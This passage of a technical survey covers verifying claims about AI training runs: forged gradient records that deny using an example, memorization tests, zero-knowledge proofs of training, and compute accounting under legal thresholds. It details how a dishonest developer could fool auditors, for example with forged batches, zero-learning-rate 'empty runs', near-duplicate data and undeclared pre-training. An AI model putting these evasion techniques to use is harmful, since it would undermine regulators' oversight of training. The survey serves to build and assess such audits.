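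Their experiment is closer to the practical case. They trained LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network, on the 60,000 images of MNIST and picked steps that had used a particular image. For each step they drew many random batches without that image, computed the update from each, and kept the batch whose result was closest to the logged checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about 0.000001. When they could choose from only 1,000 of the images, it was still below 0.0001.

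The search needs one gradient for every candidate batch. An image that appears once in each of 20 epochs is used in 20 steps, so with 200 candidates per step the forger computes 4,000 gradients. With batches of 100, training takes 12,000 steps, each with one gradient. Forging a record that leaves out one image therefore takes a third as much computation as retraining, and removing three images separately would take as much as retraining.

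### Using a forged record to deny that an example was used

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turns this into a defence against accusations based on membership inference attacks. A membership inference attack is a statistical test used to guess whether a model was trained on a given example, for instance because the model's loss on it is suspiciously low. The accused owner responds with a forged record that omits the example, called a proof of repudiation. This record shows that the owner could have reached almost the same weights without the example, which casts doubt on the accusation.

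An owner may want to prepare such a record for every example in the dataset. Searching separately for each one would take too much computation, so Kong and colleagues reuse substitute batches. At every training step, they split the dataset into a few parts. For each part, they find one good batch that contains none of its examples and use that batch for every example in that part. They also use one forged record for each group of examples. With 50,000 examples, 200 candidate batches, five parts and groups of ten, this takes 6,000 gradients per step instead of 10 million.

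They report valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. A repudiation is valid if the forged model's weights are close to the real ones and five membership tests give the same results on both models. That is a reasonable standard for undermining a membership test, but meeting it doesn't show that the records would pass if a verifier replayed them with a tolerance based on measured rounding noise.

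The use of unusual examples is harder to deny. In logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, the gradient from a single example is a multiple of that example. Suppose the disputed picture is the only one in which a certain pixel isn't black. Only that picture can change the weight attached to that pixel, so no other picture can replace it in a batch of one. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this for logistic regression, and argue that outliers are also hard to replace in larger models. A forger can probably deny having used one of ten thousand similar product reviews more easily than a rare medical scan.

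### How forging errors compare with rounding noise

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, disputed that these substitutions count as forgeries. They give conditions, quick to check on a real checkpoint, under which no other set of examples produces exactly the same update. All the checkpoints they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had declared forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. In a talk notice, Baluta compared unforgeability to collision resistance, which makes it impractical to find two files with the same hash, and suggested that courts could use it to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

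A training step can be unforgeable if the gradients of all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Two different batches then can't have the same average gradient. LeNet has 61,706 weights, which is enough for 60,000 gradients to be independent.

The disagreement is therefore about how much error the verifier should accept. Baluta and colleagues allow none, because the same program with the same seeds on the same machine should repeat its results exactly. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that verifiers often don't have the original machine. They measured how large the errors are in honest cases and compared the errors from forgeries with them.

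For each of four small models, they logged a run, repeated every step ten times from its logged checkpoint, and recorded the largest difference. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it was at most about one millionth. It was larger when they trained in the 16-bit formats that developers use for speed. These are the largest honest errors, in millionths:

| Model and data | Weights | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
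| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 | 122 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 61,706 | 9.0 | 66 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 47 | – |
| VGG-mini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | 74 | 597 |

They then forged batches using the published attacks. When they had to replace every example in a batch, the forged error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic and in float16. In bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits, it was still about 100 times as large.

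Replacing a single example is easier, since the rest of the batch stays the same. In bfloat16, with one image replaced in a batch of 100, the forged error was the same size as the honest one or about ten times larger. In the other formats it was between ten and nearly 100,000 times larger, depending on the image and the stage of training. Suliman and colleagues attribute this variation to the loss on the replaced example. Once the model has learned an example well, that example's gradient is tiny, and any other well-learned example can replace it. Early in training the gradient is large and good substitutes are rare, and the forger can't avoid this stage because the example has to be replaced in every epoch.

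### What this means for the tolerance

Suliman and colleagues conclude that the existing attacks can't fool a verifier who sets δ no higher than the honest error. But that verifier has to know the honest error, which depends on the hardware. LeNet's steps could be repeated to within about 0.00000001 on the GPU that produced them, and to within 0.0000001 on a different type. With deterministic library settings, the error fell to zero on the same GPU but rose to 0.000001 between the two types.

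A verifier that measures noise only on its own machine may therefore set δ at 0.00000001 and reject an honest prover who used another GPU. If it raises δ to 0.000001 to avoid this, δ reaches the error that Thudi and colleagues achieved in their forgeries with large batches. A sensible verifier would find out which hardware and number format the prover used, measure honest errors between that hardware and its own, and set δ just above them. Values from other studies can't replace these measurements. Jia and colleagues' largest single-step error for ResNet-20 was about 0.07, and a verifier that used this value for LeNet would accept any of these forgeries.

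Making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update defends against tiny invented steps but does little against data forging. If a logged update has length 0.01 and the substitute batch's update differs from it by 0.0001, the relative error is 1%, which Fang and colleagues' rule with α = 1 would easily accept. Detecting data forging requires a tolerance close to the actual noise, or the exact replay described in the previous section.

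Spot checks are also weaker against this kind of forgery. To delete one image, the forger falsifies 20 of 12,000 steps. A verifier who replays a random 1% of the steps has only an 18% chance of including a falsified one.

### Whether exact substitutes exist

If the verifier demands an exact match, the forger needs a different batch with exactly the same gradient. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving deletion, calls this exact forgery. Its definition also includes substitute batches of a different size, because the forger only has to preserve the deleted example's influence.

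For fully connected networks with ordinary class labels, Suliman and colleagues prove that no two different single examples have the same gradient. With larger batches the answer changes. Let d be the number of input values, b the batch size and d₁ the width of the first hidden layer. If

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

then infinitely many altered batches have the same gradient as the original. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 100 hidden units the condition holds for batches of 115 images or more. It never holds if the first hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.

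The altered images usually aren't valid, because pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the solutions contain fractions or values outside that range. Rounding them changes the gradient. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid solution and conjecture that there is none, even for very simple models.

Nearly every possible batch has an exact substitute, meaning another batch with the same stored gradient, so the difficulty lies in finding one. A thousand MNIST-sized images take about 6.3 million bits to write down, while a LeNet gradient in 32-bit numbers takes about 2 million, so there are far more possible batches than possible gradients. But almost all of those batches are pictures of random static. Baluta and colleagues' result concerns the real examples that earlier forgers chose from, so this count doesn't contradict it.

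Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study near matches in the same spirit. They ask how much of the space of possible examples would reproduce a given gradient to within ε. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r counts certain directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. With d = 12, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.01⁵, or one ten-billionth, times a constant. A randomly drawn example will almost never serve as a forgery. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger must use strange data, which a verifier could spot by comparing the logged batches with ordinary examples.

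That inference has a gap, because the examples that reproduce a gradient include close copies of the original. If the gradient changes by at most L times the change in the input, altering one pixel by one grey level in a batch of 1,000, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves the new weights by about 0.00000004 · L. Unless L is large, that is about the size of the rounding noise between GPUs. The altered picture still looks natural but has a different hash. A company could therefore replace a file with a near-duplicate and truthfully say that the original is not in its dataset. Anyone checking for absence has to search for similar content as well as matching hashes. Text is less exposed to this trick, since words can't change by an arbitrarily small amount.

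### Tying the data order to the data

A prover who commits to the dataset and its order before training can't swap batches afterwards. Choi and colleagues build this into what they call proof of training data, a protocol in which the verifier, with high probability, accepts a true account of the training data and rejects any false one that could feasibly be computed. They offer a set of tests that together catch the known attacks, but don't claim to have a provably secure protocol.

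In their scheme, the prover hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a random number of its own, and hashes the result:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), random number )

The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, which reorders all the examples. If the owner later leaves one book out of the dataset they report, the old checkpoints will no longer match it. The verifier needs only the hashes of the data to recompute the seed. It can also reserve the last examples in the order as a held-out set that the prover must not train on.

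The random number lets the prover try several runs on the same data, though it is safer for both sides to contribute to the number, as described earlier.

### The memorization test

A verifier still has to check that the checkpoints match the declared data and order. Replay does this but is expensive. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper check based on overfitting. Right after a language model has trained on a piece of text, its loss on that text is a little lower than on similar text it hasn't seen. The advantage then fades as training continues. They measure memorization of an example d by a model with weights W as

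M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the held-out loss averages 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, M is 0.15. What counts is how much M jumps over the segment in which the prover says it used the example. To test segment i, which runs from checkpoint W_(i−1) to W_i, the verifier does the following:

1. It picks a random 1% of the examples in the segment, and some held-out examples.
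2. It runs the model at both checkpoints on all of them, without training, and works out how much M rose for each example.
3. It finds the level below which the lowest 10%, say, of the held-out examples lie.
4. It counts the share of the segment's examples that also lie below that level.
5. It divides this share by the held-out share, 10%. The result, λ, is an estimated upper limit on the fraction of the segment that the prover left out.

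Suppose only 1% of the examples the model trained on fall below the level. For an honest segment, λ is 1%/10%, or 0.1. If the prover skipped half the examples, the skipped ones behave like held-out examples, so 0.5 · 1% + 0.5 · 10% = 5.5% fall below and λ is 0.55. If it skipped 5%, λ is 0.145. In each case λ is higher than the fraction skipped, but it rises as that fraction rises.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Memorization of each of the 18 segments of training data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, and this pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues used a data order other than the true one. They found the same pattern in the openly documented Pythia models, more clearly with 1 billion weights than with 70 million. The pattern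 was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small.

Invented checkpoints fail this test because training did not produce them. When Choi and colleagues replaced part of a run with a straight line between two genuine checkpoints, the usual jumps in memorization were missing. When they joined two runs, the model after the join had not memorized the text used before it.

### Data left out and data added

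To simulate a prover who exaggerates how much data it used, Choi and colleagues trained on segments with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the examples removed. When computed on 1% of the data, λ consistently separated honest segments from those missing even 5% of their examples, over 20 random seeds. A verifier can use a high λ to choose which segments to replay, but not as proof of omission, because λ is only an upper limit.

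Added data are harder to find. In one segment at the beginning, middle or end of the run, Choi and colleagues secretly added either an extra 50% of web text or 5% of program code from GitHub. The memorization test did not detect the additions, because the model had trained on all the declared examples and the verifier had no copy of the others. But the additions made the weights move unusually far in that segment, so the verifier saw a spike in the distance between checkpoints. Replaying the segment then gave weights clearly different from the logged ones.

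A prover might avoid the spike by removing as much declared data as it adds, so that the segment has its usual length, but the omission raises λ. It might instead spread the additions over the whole run so that no segment stands out, but then almost any segment the verifier picks at random will fail the replay.

Both defences fail against a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, because it causes no obvious spike and random checks will probably fall on other segments. Choi and colleagues say that, for this reason, their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights, and a prover might hide a suspicious segment by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. Liu and Sharma's checks during training caught added sequences far more reliably, but they can be relied on only if the trainer can't tamper with the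 checking program.

The memorization test should work better for someone who already suspects a particular text. A publisher could supply a book, and the verifier could look at each checkpoint for a jump in how much of it the model has memorized. A clear jump would be good evidence that the model trained on the book or a close copy, but the lack of one would prove little, since the prover may have used only a few pages or added them in a segment where memorization is weak.

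The tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any replay. They also require the verifier to see the weights, the code and at least some of the data. They don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because those data don't exist until training is under way, so nobody can commit to them beforehand. The tests therefore wouldn't cover a negotiating agent trained through practice bargaining.

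### Signs of data order and shared origin in finished weights

Sometimes a checker has no checkpoints, only a finished model whose owner denies any connection with someone else's run. If that run's data order was random, the order can serve as evidence. Memorization fades as training continues, so a model derived from the run might do better on examples that came late in the order, while an unrelated model would do so only by chance.

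Suppose the original trainer ranks 10,000 training examples by their position in the run and, separately, by the other model's loss on them. For an unrelated model, the correlation between the two rankings would be about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A correlation of 0.05 in the expected direction would arise by chance about once in three million tests. The calculation needs no assumption about the text itself, but the order must have been fixed in advance, since anyone can sort a dataset by a model's losses afterwards and claim that order as the original one.

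Similar weights can also suggest that two networks share an ancestor. A copy that has had only a little further training stays much closer to its parent than an independently trained network would be. A thief can disguise this by renumbering the units in each hidden layer, which moves the weights far from the parent's without changing the network's behaviour. Anyone comparing the weights therefore has to match up the units first.

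A model that starts from another model's weights inherits the effects of that model's training data. Even a complete record of the last stage of training can't show that a text was not used if the starting weights came from a model trained on it.

| Claim | Method that supports it | What it depends on or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: the run used this example | Commitment to data and order, then replay of the steps that used it; a jump in memorization adds evidence | Without a prior commitment, a forged batch could name the example |
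| Inclusion: the run used nearly all the declared data | Memorization test on 1% of each segment (Choi and colleagues) | Gives an upper limit on omissions; suspicious segments need replay |
| Exclusion: the run did not use this example | Commitment to data and order, exact replay of every step, and a search of the data for near-copies | Spot checks usually miss a few false steps; earlier training of the starting weights needs its own record |
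| Exclusion: the run used no large body of undeclared data | Comparison of distances between checkpoints, then replay of unusual and random segments | Misses small additions in a few segments |
| Completeness: the run used the declared data and nothing else | Commitment and exact replay from random initial weights to the finished model | Costs about as much as training; the verifier sees the data |
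| Shared origin: this model descends from that run | Correlation with a committed random data order, or comparison of weights | Shows descent, but not what else either model learned from |

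## Proving a training run in zero knowledge

A verifier has to see the data and repeat the whole run to confirm by replay that the run used the declared data and nothing else. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both. The prover produces a file that anyone can check, usually in under a minute, without seeing the data or the weights. But making the file takes far more computation than the training did.

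### What the proof states

Garg, Goel and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The prover publishes a commitment to its dataset and another to its finished weights, then proves a statement of this form:

"I know data D and weights W that match these commitments, and W = Train(D)."

Train is the training algorithm with all its settings, including the random seed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that although D and W stay secret, the algorithm usually doesn't, because the verifier has to know which computation the proof is about. A developer that treats its training method as a trade secret would have to reveal it.

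*ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, lists the properties such a proof needs:

- Completeness: a prover who really trained W on D can produce a proof that the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a prover whose proof passes must know data and weights for which the statement is true, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about D or W beyond the commitments and the truth of the statement.

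The definition of soundness must require that the prover knows the data. Infinitely many datasets share any given hash, so a dataset that fits the commitments almost certainly exists, and the verifier would learn almost nothing from a proof that one does.

To show that a proof leaks nothing, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that has no access to the secrets but produces transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones. *zkDL* (2023) presents an early system for neural networks and proves that it has such a simulator. The simulator's only input is whether the training was correct. If it can still produce a convincing transcript, a real transcript can't contain usable information about the data or weights.

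These guarantees hold for the protocol as specified, but the code can fail to implement it correctly. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured the speed of several provers, including a reworked version of zkLLM, which proves that a language model produced a given output. In that version, they could change the model's weights and the proof still passed, because the code never tied the weights' values to the claim.

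### From a gradient step to equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the prover first has to write the training step as equations between whole numbers. For example, suppose a model with a single weight w predicts w · x for an input x. With target t and loss ½(w · x − t)², the gradient is (w · x − t) · x. If w = 0.5, x = 2, t = 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the prediction is 1, the error is −2, the gradient is −4, and the new weight is 0.9.

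Now store every number in hundredths, so that w = 50, x = 200, t = 300 and η = 10. Multiplying two such numbers gives ten-thousandths, so each product needs a division by 100, which may leave a remainder r:

w · x = 100 · a + r₁

e = a − t

e · x = 100 · g + r₂

η · g = 100 · u + r₃

w′ = w − u

The prover fills in a = 100, e = −200, g = −400, u = −40 and w′ = 90, with all remainders zero. Each equation is a constraint, and the secret values that satisfy them all are the witness. The prover must also show that every remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise it could claim a = 99 with r₁ = 100, which satisfies the first equation but gives the wrong prediction.

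In a real network, most constraints come from matrix products. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B. Recomputing C takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm instead picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. A wrong C almost never passes this check if the arithmetic is exact and done modulo a large prime.

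Large-model provers mostly use a related method called sumcheck. It checks a claim about a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a small polynomial. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

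### Why training takes more work to prove than inference

A proof of inference covers one forward pass through the network. A training step adds a backward pass, in which each matrix product from the forward pass requires two more, one for the gradient of the inputs and one for the gradient of the weights. The optimizer then updates every weight, and Adam's update includes a square root and a division for each. Inference proofs can all use the same commitment to the weights because the weights never change, but full training changes them at every step, so the prover has to commit to them again each time.

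Proving is slow even for a single pass. AI chips get their speed from 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

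A run of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 proofs, so researchers combine them into one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, which the prover can turn into constraints. The proof for step i then shows both that a valid proof exists for the weights after step i − 1 and that one correct step leads from those weights to the next. The last proof covers the whole run and can stay the same size however long the run was. Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation. It reduces the verifier's work, but the prover still has to prove every step.

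### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues' practical protocol covered logistic regression. The prover in *zkDL* handled image networks with tens of millions of weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that folds the steps as above. Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length of Jia and colleagues' ResNet-20 run, would take more than two years.

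Proofs for language models began with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Because most weights stay fixed, the prover can commit to them once. VeriLoRA, a LoRA prover, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* goes further and folds the step proofs into one certificate for the whole run. These are the main figures:

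| System | Model | Proving one step | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | about 15 min | – | – |
| VeriLoRA | 7 billion parameters | 253 s | – | 40 s |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | 327 s | – | 47 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | not stated | 17–31 s | 4–6 MB | under 0.2 s |

The VeriLoRA figures come from Xia and colleagues, who ran it on 2,048 tokens per step. Their proofs took somewhat longer than the two to four minutes its developers had reported. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues reported that the proof took 11,100 times as long as an ordinary step, whereas the developers had reported a ratio of about 1,000. The lower figure is more plausible. A ratio of 11,100 implies that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds, but the forward pass alone needs about 29 trillion operations, which would take the GPU about 0.09 seconds at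 top speed. Xia and colleagues' baseline probably left out part of the work that the proof covers.

Proving a thousand steps at 253 seconds each takes 70 hours. A business might accept that for a small fine-tuning job whose result it has to defend in court. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* would need five to nine hours on two to four GPUs for the same number of steps, but its speed is hard to judge without knowing the size of the model.

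That system can also prove facts about the data. The prover commits to a manifest that lists sources, licences and quotas, and the proof shows that every batch came from the committed data and kept within the quotas. It can do this without revealing which examples went into which batch. The manifest could still be wrong about where a text came from.

All these systems use whole-number approximations like the one in the example, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally performs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%. The proof applies only to the approximated run, so the developer has to release the weights from that run.

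### A sound proof of an empty run

Soundness stops a prover from proving a false statement, but a true statement may be worth nothing. Suppose the statement is "I know a dataset, initial weights and settings from which 1,000 steps of gradient descent lead to the committed final weights." A thief enters the stolen weights as the initial weights and sets the learning rate to zero. Every step is then

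W_i = W_(i−1) − 0 · gradient = W_(i−1)

After 1,000 steps the weights are unchanged. Every constraint holds, so the proof passes, as completeness requires. The data have no effect, so the thief can list any dataset. If the thief may also choose the number of steps, it can declare a single step and avoid most of the proving work.

A rule that the learning rate must be above zero doesn't help, because a prover can make it tiny, as in the infinitesimal update attack. Rounding can also erase the updates in a run whose learning rate looks normal. In the example with hundredths, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.4 give 1 · 40 = 100 · 0 + 40, so the update is zero. Real systems keep more digits, but a verifier should still confirm that ordinary updates don't round to zero.

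The remedy is to include the advance commitments recommended for replay in the statement being proved, so that it fixes the data, the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* starts from a public model to fix the initial weights.

The choice of weights can also undermine claims about a model's size. Xia and colleagues note that a provider can keep a large model's architecture but pick weights that make it compute only what a much smaller model would, and a proof of correct inference would still pass.

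### Proving the result instead of the run

Some proofs skip the run and certify a property of the finished weights. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that a model lies close to the best possible one for its dataset. This works for convex problems such as logistic regression, where the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. If the loss curves upward by at least m in every direction, the distance from the weights W to the optimum W* satisfies

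‖W − W*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖ / m

If the gradient has length 0.001 and m = 0.1, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. Showing this takes only one gradient over the whole dataset, however many steps the training took.

Such a proof does not show which algorithm the prover ran, how much computation it used, or whether it trained the model at all. For a convex model, that hardly matters to someone who wants a correct model, because every honest run produces nearly the same one. The same reasoning does not apply to deep networks, because they have no single optimum to compare a model with.

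Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, certify a language model's loss on text that an auditor chooses:

1. The auditor chooses the measure, normally the loss at predicting the next word, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor sends the test text.
4. The trainer runs the model on it and proves the resulting value.

The trainer commits to the weights before it sees the text, so it can't tune them to the test. Proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, since the proof covers only a forward pass. On 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. These times cover only the network's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to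 whole numbers, which may score slightly differently from the model in use.

Despite the words "proof of training" in its title, *zkLLMPoT* proves a committed model's loss on a given text, not how its weights were produced. It doesn't show the dataset, the objective, the number of steps or the compute, and a thief could commit to a stolen model and prove the same loss as its owner. The loss is also a narrow behavioural fact, since a low average doesn't rule out a backdoor that the auditor's text never triggers.

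An auditor can choose other measures, such as the difference in loss between two groups of people or the loss on a single document. A publisher can use the loss on its book to test whether a hidden model has memorized the book. A low loss is only statistical evidence, and it has the weaknesses of membership inference described in the previous section.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes a certificate of how well a model will do on new data. The prover proves it relative to a committed training set without showing the verifier the data, and the verifier doesn't assume that the prover followed any prescribed training steps. Unlike Liang and colleagues' proof, this ties the claim to a dataset, but it still doesn't show how the model was trained.

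Proofs of differentially private training check only one rule of the training process. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence a model. At each step, the trainer shrinks large gradients from single examples and adds random noise, and the proof shows that it did both. Even this narrow proof can take on the order of 100 hours for CIFAR-10, according to Liang and colleagues.

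### Proving samples of a very large run

None of these methods covers the full training of a leading language model. In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design that they estimate would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They want regulators to be able to check claims such as "this run used less than 10^25 operations", the level above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers. Companies now report such figures themselves.

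The protocol has five stages:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a single hash that covers a detailed specification of the run, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The trainer runs one full training step on them and proves it, which ties the specification to code that really runs on its GPUs.
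3. During training, the trainer hashes six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step and links the hashes in a chain. A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic on the cables between machines.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain and reveals its seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer must prove.
5. The trainer re-runs those steps and proves that the selected entries are correct.

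Without the network device, a trainer could invent consistent hashes for a computation that never happened. The device can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow a cheaper version that uses a network card with signed software, but that version depends on hardware attestation.

Unlike most proofs of training, this one keeps the specification secret. The checking program is public and reads the specification as a private input, so the auditor sees only its hash.

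To check one entry of a layer's output, the prover opens the committed row of inputs and the committed column of weights, and proves that their dot product equals the committed output. If the trainer sent that output to another machine, the same value must appear in the message the auditor's device recorded.

The proof follows the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including the order of additions and the rounding after each one. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and expresses the rules for combining them as constraints on whole numbers. A multiplication followed by an addition takes about 90 constraints. Freivalds' algorithm, which checks that AB = C by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r, doesn't work because the two sides are computed with different orders of addition and different rounding, so even an honest result would fail. The design therefore relies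 on random samples.

With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing errors in 1% of an array's entries is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, the chance rises to 1%. Errors confined to a few steps are also hard to catch, as with any spot check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this and claim only that their protocol detects large-scale cheating.

### How firm the 2–10% estimate is

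Only part of the estimate rests on measurement. The proof needs bit-exact training, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much that slows a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. Training steps took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5%, and that the proofs would add about $326,000 to a $100 million run. The team applies these figures to Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly 60 times as large as the one they tested. The measurements also leave out tensor parallelism, which splits single layers among GPUs. Existing methods for making tensor parallelism bit-exact reduce the data rate between GPUs by 64% to 89%, and the team hopes to avoid most of that loss with new software.

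Baker's factor of 500,000 is an estimate for proving the whole run, whereas the 2–10% is for the new design, which gets nearly all its saving from proving only a tiny sample. A full proof in the GPU's own arithmetic would take even more computation than Baker's estimate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, or about 11,000 multiplications with their additions. The same GPU performs over a hundred trillion of these per second in training, so proving every one would take roughly ten billion times as long as the run.

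The estimated cost of the proofs looks too low, because the figure of $14,000 for proving a full step assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so each step of the assumed 100,000-step run would process about 150 million. Every entry in a weight gradient is a sum over all tokens in the batch, so checking one entry would require about 70,000 times as many multiplications for that sum as the estimate allows. The trainer might avoid this by committing to partial sums over small groups of tokens, which the auditor could then sample. Some increase would be affordable, since the estimate puts the proofs at only about 0.3% of the training budget.

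Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a backward pass through a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this among thirteen open problems and call it their riskiest milestone. Their first target is a model with only one million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months.

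Hardware errors could cause an honest trainer to fail the audit. GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting it, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect about 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. Because a single error looks the same as tampering, the auditor needs a rule for isolated mismatches, but a lenient rule could let a dishonest trainer hide changes among them.

### What the design leaves out

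For claims about compute, each step proof carries a running total of operations, which must stay below the trainer's declared limit. Large-scale cheating is easy to catch in several ways. If a trainer used twice the declared data, for instance, half its batches would contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks would expose this with 99% probability. Extra steps would show up as extra traffic on the cables.

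But the total leaves out any computation done before the initial weights, and the protocol doesn't prove where those weights came from. As in the empty run, a developer could do much of the training beforehand. It could secretly train for 9 × 10^24 operations, commit to the result as its initial weights, and then declare a run of another 9 × 10^24. Each total is below the European threshold, but their sum, 1.8 × 10^25, is above it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of the initial weights' origin as a later addition, which isn't ready. Generating those weights from a jointly drawn seed would close this gap for a model trained from scratch.

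The design covers only dense pre-training, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for any one token. The specification can't list the exact computation in advance for these models because the router's choices depend on the data. The trainer would also have to commit to those choices and prove that the router made them.

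Reinforcement learning is also excluded, because the model generates its own training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds, so that the same weights must produce the same text, and writing the reward rule into the specification. If another trained model gives the reward, that model needs its own training proof. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a simple program can check the answers. Training would be harder to prove for an agent that learns by practice bargaining, since its training text also depends on its opponents. The trainer would have to commit to the opponents' weights and seeds or, if the opponents were people, to a record of what they said.

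## Checking a claimed compute budget and the hardware that reports it

The step proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose can keep a declared run under a limit, but they don't cover computation that the developer never declares. A developer can show that a model took at least a certain amount of computation by proving that one piece of work took place, but to show that it took no more, the developer has to explain what all its chips were doing.

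Legal thresholds require the harder proof. Besides the European threshold of 10^25 operations, an American executive order used 10^26 until its revocation in 2025.

### What a training record shows about compute

A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. A model with 7 billion weights that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs

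6 · (7 × 10^9) · (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

A sound training record of this run shows that the developer did about that much computation. It doesn't show what else went into the model:

- The developer may have trained five versions and kept the best. The total is then 4.2 × 10^23, but the record of the chosen run looks the same.
- A larger "teacher" model may have written the training text. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so a teacher with 70 billion weights would need 2.8 × 10^23 operations to write 2 trillion tokens, more than three times the recorded run. If the teacher itself trained on 2 trillion tokens, that took another 8.4 × 10^23.
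- The developer may have trained the model further after the last checkpoint in the record. Another 20 billion tokens would add only 1% to the compute, but could change the model's behaviour a great deal.

Whoever writes the compute limit has to decide whether the teacher model's compute counts. Whichever they choose, a verifier couldn't apply the rule with only the student's record.

### Accounting for all the chips

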